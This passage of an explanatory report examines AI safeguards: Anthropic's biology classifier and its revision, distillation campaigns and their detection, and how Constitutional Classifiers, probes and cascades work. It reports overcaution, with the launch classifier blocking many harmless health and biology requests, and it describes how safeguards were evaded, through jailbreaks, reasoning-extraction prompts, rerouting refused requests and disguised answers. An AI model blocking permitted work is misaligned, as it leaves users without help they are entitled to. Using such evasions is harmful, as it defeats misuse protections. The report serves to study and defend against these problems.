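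The near-total blocking at Fable 5's launch went much further than that. Anthropic argues that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the launch, thezvi described the range of blocked biology questions as "sometimes comically" broad. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task.

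On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had revised the classifier. Its staff rewrote the constitution, describing benign uses in detail so that the rules would clearly allow them, and asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. They then used the new rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier on it. They checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research while letting more benign requests through.

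The table compares the intended treatment before and after the change.

| Type of request | At launch in June 2026 | After the August 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Block | Block |
| Dual-use research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | Block | Block |
| Very likely benign, but close to dual-use research | Block | Block some as a safety margin |
| Clearly benign, such as a question about symptoms or a biology lesson | Block many | Allow |

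The update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Most of the newly allowed requests were ones Anthropic had never considered very dangerous. People who ask about their lab results are now much more likely to get an answer from Fable 5, and health professionals can get more help with clinical work. Virologists gained much less, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

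The published biology rules are less detailed than the four cybersecurity categories because they name whole fields. Molecular design, for example, includes work on both medicines and toxins. In one of the misuse cases, a researcher used computers to redesign toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Blocking the whole field stops such work, but also stops a company designing a treatment.

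The August announcement concerned biology and included no separate rules for chemistry. But in the expert tests of Mythos 5, chemists had rated the model's help more highly than biologists typically did, so the evidence does not suggest that chemistry needs less protection.

### Whether severe but unlikely harm justifies broad blocking

Anthropic defends its broad rules by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so preventing it is worth many false positives. The strength of this argument depends on how much the blocking reduces the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people. Blocking dual-use biology on Fable 5 would then save an average of 10 lives a year if it lowered the yearly probability of such a pandemic by one in a million, or 1,000 if it lowered it by one in 10,000.

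Delaying one important drug could plausibly cause more than 10 deaths, so blocking might be harmful on balance in the first case and beneficial in the second. Nobody has measured the actual change in probability. Expert exercises cannot measure it, because they test what a model can do, not how many groups would try to misuse it.

Some evidence suggests that such groups exist. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Its own case studies show that scientists doing high-risk research want to use its models, but don't establish that any of these scientists were building a weapon.

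The harm to research is also uncertain, but it could be large. According to Anthropic, its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates for drug design. Fable 5 blocks this kind of work. However, the company is still investigating the candidates, and faster design does not shorten clinical trials, so the tenfold figure is weak evidence of how much sooner patients would receive a treatment.

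Blocking a task has little benefit and does little harm if Opus 5 can do it nearly as well as the restricted model, because neither attackers nor scientists lose much by being blocked.

Strict rules make more sense at first, because a developer can relax a rule later but cannot take back advice that has already helped someone make a weapon. Biologists also lost little at launch compared with the alternative Anthropic describes, which was to delay Fable 5 and leave them without it. This reasoning weakens the longer the restrictions last. Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research in November, five months after the original launch, and patients cannot recover the time lost if a treatment arrives late.

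Blocking also achieves less if attackers can find help elsewhere. The request about chikungunya came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

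The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search these for harmful content, and its staff then read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Stricter rules for the public would not have closed this gap, because the classifiers that enforce the rules were not running there.

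The case for blocking based on catastrophic risk is strongest for research in which Fable 5 gives an expert team substantial help that the team could not get elsewhere. It is weak for everyday health questions, because blocking them prevents almost no harm. The August rewrite therefore removed a burden that was hard to justify. The burden on professional scientists is a harder problem. Anthropic hopes to reduce it by giving vetted researchers more permissive access, including through its Life Sciences Verification Program, while keeping the broad rules for everyone else.

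## Detecting attempts to distill a model

Each request in a distillation campaign can be harmless on its own, so developers look for patterns across many requests and accounts. They also look for attempts to make a model reveal its reasoning, which is especially valuable to someone trying to copy the model.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a teacher model produces training data and a student model learns from it. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, the idea goes back to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small model could learn from a larger model's labels and retain much of its knowledge. In 2019, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face used the method to build DistilBERT. It was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the Google language model it learned from, but achieved 97% of BERT's performance.

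To distill a language model through its API, a developer writes many prompts that exercise the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then trains the student on these records. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

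L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student assigns. The loss would reach zero only if the student were certain to write the same answer. With enough varied examples, the student also begins to answer new prompts as the teacher would.

A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply scores for this kind of training. Other copiers want the teacher to write the tasks, since reinforcement learning can require tens of thousands of them.

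### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a programmer asks why a program crashes, and the answer is a one-line fix. A student model trained on this answer gets only a few tokens of data, which don't show how to find such a fix. The chain of thought might run to thousands of tokens, in which the teacher model tests one function, rules it out and finds the fault elsewhere. A student trained on these steps can learn how to search for faults as well as what the fix looks like.

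OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly explains that reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out. To study how much this matters for cybersecurity, OpenAI trains copies of the same student model and measures how much more cyber skill they gain from the teacher's exact reasoning than from what users can normally see, which includes final answers and summaries of the reasoning.

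### Permitted and prohibited distillation

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method. Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they can allow customers to do it too. Techzine notes that in October 2024, OpenAI encouraged developers to distill its leading models through its API and gave them instructions. Google's Gemini was the basis for some prominent early research on reasoning models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

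Customers need the provider's permission to distill a model. Anthropic forbids customers to develop competing models with Claude and, citing national security, doesn't offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell whether distillation is permitted, because the same prompt and answer could be acceptable training data inside Anthropic but breach its terms if a competitor collected them.

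### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of running large distillation campaigns against Claude. It said the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of similar conduct in a letter to two US senators. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that this campaign allegedly ran from April 22 to June 5 and used almost 25,000 accounts.

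| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning over many steps, software engineering, long tasks |

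DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produced reasoning data on a large scale. Moonshot later also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

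Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other providers. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The February report describes this evidence but omits the underlying records, so outsiders cannot use it to check the attributions.

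Other US developers report similar attempts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train its R1 model, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain its reasoning. That is close to the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, but far below the totals for MiniMax and Alibaba.

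### Why limits on each account can miss a campaign

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could plausibly reach that total in a few weeks. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day.

If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, 25,000 accounts could still have sent 2.5 million a day and completed the whole Alibaba campaign in less than 12 days. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

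Some accounts could be much more active than these averages. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, and a limit per account might have caught some of them. But someone copying a model can avoid such limits by opening more accounts.

Proxy services make this easier by reselling access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers. An account in such a network can look more like a normal user's than one used only to collect training data.

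### Signals in requests and across accounts

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. The prompt seems harmless by itself, and a business could easily write it. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

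To detect coordination, Anthropic compares information about the accounts as well as their prompts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Each signal is weak evidence by itself (members of the same family might share a credit card), but several together are stronger evidence that one organization controls the accounts.

Finding such patterns requires stored records. Anthropic keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. It then deletes almost all of this data, so a copier who spreads a campaign over several months might still be hard to detect.

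Attempts to extract reasoning are easier to recognize than coordination because a single request can reveal them. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic trained two classifiers to recognize requests that directly or indirectly seek the model's full reasoning. These classifiers can stop an answer immediately, while evidence of coordination may emerge only after a campaign has collected many answers.

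Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began. Fast bans matter because copiers working at the average rate of the alleged Alibaba campaign would collect about 53,000 exchanges in two hours.

### Legitimate work that looks similar

None of the signals is unique to distillation. The table gives examples of legitimate work that could produce each one.

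| Signal | Use in distillation | Legitimate work that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests about one skill | Collecting coding examples for a student model | Running a large coding benchmark |
| Repeated prompts with small changes | Covering many variations of a task | Applying the same instructions to thousands of company documents |
| Requests for grades or training examples | Training a competing model | Testing a company's own product, or studying synthetic data |
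| Similar prompts from many accounts | Spreading a campaign over fraudulent accounts | Students working on the same assignment |
| Requests for detailed reasoning | Teaching a student the intermediate steps | Learning mathematics or checking an analysis |

Synthetic-data research is particularly hard to distinguish from distillation because it uses the same procedure. Researchers ask a model for thousands of examples and train another model on them. They might be building a small medical text classifier or studying how errors pass from one model to another. The text of the requests may not show whether the resulting model would compete with Claude.

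Coordination between accounts is probably a better signal of distillation than the volume of requests. An evaluation laboratory can run a benchmark through one account in its own name and has little reason to use hundreds of false identities. But students on separate accounts may send nearly identical prompts. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, which copiers often exploit, so honest students may face extra checks.

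*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity or biology classifiers may have caused these blocks, so they are not clear evidence that the distillation classifier made mistakes. Blocking can still distort a benchmark, because the score no longer measures Fable 5 if a weaker model answers some of the questions.

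### Protecting the reasoning

Detection may fail, so developers also limit what a copier can collect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show users a model's full reasoning. Anthropic instead shows a summary that lets users follow the general approach. This summary is also useful to copiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists attempts to extract the summary among the activities that the distillation classifier covers on Fable 5 and 5.1.

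Hiding the reasoning creates a technical problem because the model may need it later to continue a long task. Anthropic's API sends the reasoning to the developer's program in protected blocks, which the program returns with its next request. Someone trying to copy the model can edit the earlier conversation to try to make the model reveal what the blocks contain.

Anthropic responded with a feature called preserved thinking, which prevents API customers from editing certain parts of the earlier context. With Fable 5.1, it applied only to accounts created on or after August 31. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic extended it to all API accounts with Fable 5.2.

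Under the protection described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API rejects a request if a program changes the instructions, the available tools or earlier messages and then returns the old reasoning blocks. Programmers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead, so that the model continues without that reasoning. The API also removes blocks that come from an unlinked account, which prevents a network of accounts from freely exchanging them. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the blocks they produce, so someone trying to copy a model cannot pass them to an older model with weaker protections.

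Honest developers have to adapt to these rules. An application might add a tool halfway through a task for ordinary reasons and receive an error. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to another model, that model continues without the earlier reasoning, which can make the next answer slower and more expensive.

Fallback protects less against distillation than it does in the other domains. If Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request, someone trying to distill the model still gets an answer to train on, though a weaker one. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic's automatic fallback does not send a request to another model if the classifiers blocked it as an attempt to extract reasoning.

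Researchers have also looked for ways to make a model's output less useful for distillation. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher chooses its tokens. The teacher's owner uses another model as a stand-in for the student to estimate how training on each possible token would affect the student's performance, then makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that would lower that performance. The aim is to produce text that still leads to a good answer but is poor training data.

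A stronger adjustment gives more protection but can make the teacher's own answers worse. The owner also has to assume that the stand-in is similar enough to the copier's student. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers, but it did not say which methods it would use.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5 that users would be able to see its interventions against distillation. The hidden changes were part of separate limits on frontier model development. Techzine appears to confuse these two safeguards when it reports that Fable 5 secretly gives unhelpful answers when it detects distillation.

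### Detection and error rates

Anthropic's February report gave neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company measured this data in reasoning tokens.

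This measure leaves out copying from final answers alone, which could continue even if Anthropic stopped every attempt to obtain reasoning. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected campaign could make the reduction look larger than it is. Copiers may also have moved to other providers, which would reduce extraction from Claude without ending distillation.

The reduction also does not measure the classifiers' detection rate, the share of distillation requests they catch. Extraction could fall because the classifiers catch more requests, because Anthropic bans accounts sooner, or because preserved thinking makes the attempts fail.

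Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. If this refers to individual requests, the classifiers would wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests. The average customer would rarely notice, but the errors may not be spread evenly across customers. An evaluator running 10,000 similar questions would expect fewer than 10 blocks if the errors were random, but if the repeated format triggered the classifier, it could block a large part of the test.

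Mistaken blocks can also cost legitimate customers money, because Anthropic now charges for some requests that its distillation classifier blocks before the model produces any output. It does this to make repeated attacks more expensive, and says it applies the charge where its false positive rates are lowest.

Anthropic says the system is about as robust as its safeguards against helping people build biological weapons. This claim and both rates come from the company's own measurements, which KultureGeek notes are not an independent audit.

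OpenAI has published tests in which automated attackers adapted to its safeguards and tried to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards. They also don't measure how often OpenAI detects campaigns that collect only answers, or how often it blocks legitimate users.

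### Safety and commercial motives

Besides the risk that someone releases a copy without safeguards, Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. In an April memo, the White House also warned foreign organizations about industrial-scale efforts to harvest the capabilities of US AI systems.

The strength of this argument depends on what the copies learn. Interconnects calls the performance benefit to Chinese companies the core question. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from US models, but its February report does not measure how much the student models improved. The improvement can't be determined from the number of exchanges, because one company may choose better prompts than another or use the data more effectively.

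The copiers in the February campaigns mostly wanted coding, reasoning and tool use, which are valuable in commercial products. Anthropic did not list biological weapons or cyberattacks among the campaigns' targets. OpenAI points out that a student model could still become more dangerous, because skills learned from harmless programming answers may also help with cyberattacks.

Critics can reply that the safeguards protect the companies' businesses. Techzine argues that AI developers can only make their large investments profitable if competitors cannot easily copy their products. A company that copies a model can sell a similar product without having paid to develop the original. OpenAI encouraged distillation in 2024 and now warns about it. Commercial interests could explain this change, but so could safety concerns, since models have become more dangerous since then and OpenAI had originally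 invited distillation on its own terms.

Anthropic also openly makes the economic argument. In its letter about Alibaba, it warned that distillation could turn US investment in AI into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". It asked Congress for stricter export controls on chips and for penalties against companies that run distillation campaigns. The campaigns also help Anthropic argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

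Anthropic has given up some revenue to stop distillers. KultureGeek reports that it turned away business worth trillions of paid tokens. At Fable 5.1's standard prices, a trillion tokens would cost between $10 million and $50 million, depending on the mix of input and output. But a company concerned only with profit might do the same if it expected a cheaper copy to take more revenue later.

Anthropic's rule against developing competing models is broader than the safety argument requires, because it also covers a competitor that would add equally strong safeguards. A narrower rule could allow distillation by developers that agree to outside checks. Such a rule would not help with covert campaigns, because Anthropic cannot check the safeguards of a company that hides its identity.

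The safety case is therefore strongest for blocking covert campaigns that target models with unusual cyber or biological abilities. For other models, the case depends on results such as those OpenAI is seeking from its student models. Developers have a safety reason to protect even harmless coding answers if students gain substantial offensive skill from them, but the main reason is commercial if students gain little.

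## Training and running the classifiers

Once a developer has decided what to block, it needs a classifier that can apply the rules to every conversation without making the model slow or expensive. Anthropic published its training method, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025 and a version that uses much less compute in January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described systems that run a low-compute check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on the part that needs a closer look.

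### From written rules to training examples

Few real conversations involve building a weapon, so a developer cannot easily collect enough of them to train a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write most of the training examples. They started with a constitution, a set of rules listing forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed list included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. They consider the allowed list essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

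Next, a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, wrote requests for each category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed examples where the first had refused by accident. The remaining examples teach the classifier to distinguish forbidden content from allowed content. For the rule on purification, for instance, a forbidden example might ask how to purify an ingredient of a nerve agent, and an allowed one might ask how a school class can purify table salt.

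The team then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and adding known jailbreaks. These changes don't alter the meaning of a harmful request, so its label still applies and one example can produce many. The team also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new attacks, some very long and some spread over several messages. More training data made the classifiers more robust, and more kinds of variation generally did too.

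Finally, the team added harmless requests from outside contractors, rather than from customers' conversations, to reduce false positives. The main advantage of the method is that a developer can update a classifier by changing its written rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. Its main weakness is that generated requests may differ from what customers write. Anthropic's researchers later suggested making the training data more like real traffic.

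### Scoring an answer as it streams

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the main model generated it. Waiting for the complete answer would have delayed every reply, so the output classifier estimated after each token the probability that the whole answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

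Training such a classifier is difficult because each example has only one label, which describes the complete answer. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Sharma and colleagues calculated the classifier's prediction after token t as

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max[σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)]

where zₜ is the classifier's raw score at that token and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score into a probability. The number ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. At first, the classifier learns from its score at every token, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, because harmless text later in the answer cannot undo a decision to stop it. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the answer stops at the second token.

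The software that acts on the classifier's flags also has to work. One participant in Anthropic's red-teaming program seemed to have found a universal jailbreak because of a software error. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

### What the 2025 system cost

Sharma and colleagues built two main versions of their classifiers, and their best-known results come from different versions. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No participant found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, but this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from the Claude app, which made it unusable as a product.

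The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the main model blocked 14% on its own. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

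Human red-teamers did not attack the second version, so its low refusal rate and the first version's red-teaming result do not describe the same system. When the team applied the improved method to the broader weapons rules, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. The burden on users therefore depended a good deal on how much the rules covered.

### Judging an answer together with its conversation

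*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses in the earlier design. The input classifier could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through harmless material. Because the output classifier never saw the prompt, it could miss a disguised answer. For example, an answer might replace a chemical's name with an innocent word whose meaning may be clear only from the prompt.

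These disguises can make the main model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive poor advice. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that harm the answers less.

To address both weaknesses, the team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer as the main model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. A request split into pieces often becomes recognizable in the answer because the main model has to put the pieces together to respond.

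Red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The team counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so part of the improvement could be due to chance. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model read every answer.

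### The economics of two stages

A cascade reduces the compute needed by running a lightweight classifier on everything and sending only suspicious cases to one that uses more compute. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it escalates requests instead of refusing them.

Suppose the first stage costs 1% as much computing as the main model and runs on all traffic. The second stage costs 50% as much but runs on only the 5% of traffic that the first stage escalates. The total added cost is

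1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%

Running the second-stage classifier on everything would add 50% to the cost of running the main model. For a company that spends $1 million a month on the main model, that would be $500,000 a month, compared with $35,000 for the cascade.

The saving depends on how much traffic the first stage escalates. If it escalated 20%, the added cost would rise to 11%. A developer with broad rules should expect to pay more than one that looks only for weapons requests, because more of its traffic would be escalated.

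A cascade can also miss harmful requests at either stage. If the first stage escalates 98% of them and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Developers therefore set the first stage to escalate readily.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second to run on the same traffic, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the second. If running the second stage on all traffic would have cost $1, the first stage would have cost about 33 cents and the second about 10 cents. Because the first stage made up about 77% of the cost, the team looked for a cheaper one.

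### Linear probes

While a language model processes a token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the conversation is harmful. Its formula is

pₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. The raw score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ converts it into a probability of about 82%. A real probe works in the same way with far more numbers.

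Probes need little compute because they read activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each main model, whereas a classifier that reads text can be used with several.

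The team made two changes to the usual way of training probes. First, they averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. Second, they gave some tokens more influence on training than others. If sₜ is the averaged score at token t, its weight in training is

aₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ / τ)

where the sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. The team set τ to 1. With only two tokens scoring −4 and 2, the first would receive a weight of about 0.2% and the second about 99.8%.

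This weighting helps when two conversations begin with the same harmless question but only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% during the shared opening, because half of these examples become harmful. The weighting lets the probe score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the harmful content appears. It also penalizes confident false alarms, because they receive a large weight too.

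The best probe was almost as robust as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, a serious drawback for a biology safeguard. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

### The January 2026 system

In the final system, a probe reads all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

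z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. Depending on the threshold, a low classifier score can therefore let through a request that the probe scored as suspicious.

The table shows the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for all four designs.

| Design | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
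|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% here means that the new safeguards use 3.5% as much computing as the old ones. It matches the total in the cost example only by coincidence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would use roughly 1% as much computing as the main model if it guarded traffic to Claude Opus 4.

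The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. Testing found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the team changed the rewards and some of the test questions between campaigns. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without a probe, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

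Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point increase in refusals measured in 2025. The drop is only about 32% from the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own version of the older design. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the first cascade.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a trial that ran the classifiers alongside the live service on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic presents it as a refusal rate for harmless queries, but the researchers define it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some correct refusals. The rules covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rate does not predict how often the much broader classifiers on Fable 5 would block a request. A higher escalation rate would also make those classifiers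 more expensive.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about which category of OpenAI's cyber rules the response falls into, and therefore whether the user may see it. OpenAI had already used a similar topic filter for biology with GPT-5.

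Anthropic's first stage checks for harm, while OpenAI's checks for a subject such as cybersecurity. The subject is usually easier to recognize than harm. Requests to install a security patch and to write ransomware are both clearly about cybersecurity, so a small classifier can escalate both without determining the user's intent. It may still miss a request that an attacker has disguised as something else.

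However, a topic filter also escalates all legitimate work on the subject. With the costs from the earlier example, classifying a security company's requests would add 51% to the cost of the main model if every request went to the second stage. A first stage that screened for harm could escalate less of the company's work, but this is a much harder classification task to do with very little computing.

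Such a system can be judged by its recall, the share of forbidden content that it catches, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The classifier in the invented table of 1,000 requests had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 28%. In a two-stage system, low precision mainly wastes computing power in the first stage but blocks legitimate users in the second.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking gave acceptable responses to 97.8% of a set of difficult cyber requests taken from real use. This score measures the main model's training, not the monitor's recall or precision. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", which let the model answer a dual-use question in general terms but leave out details that would help an attacker, whereas a classifier would block the answer entirely.

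In March 2026, OpenAI used the monitor's results to block high-risk messages only for customers who were outside the trusted access program and had arranged for OpenAI to keep no records of their conversations. For other customers, it relied on monitoring and later action against accounts.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added probes to public versions of Gemini. The study tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only the text sent to the model, including earlier turns in a conversation. It did not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through.

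The team's main problem was long prompts. They trained most probes on short prompts, but a Gemini user can send about a million tokens, such as several large codebases. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage can have almost no effect on the average. If 10 harmful tokens score 8 each and 9,990 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.99, nearly the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless prompt.

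The team's preferred probe instead takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. In this example, the window containing the harmful passage would score 8. The table compares this design with two older probe types and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team instructed to act as a classifier. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average.

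| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Gradually escalating attacks missed | Newly written jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe with 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because any of their many passages could trigger one. One design that relied on single high-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe also worked well when trained on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

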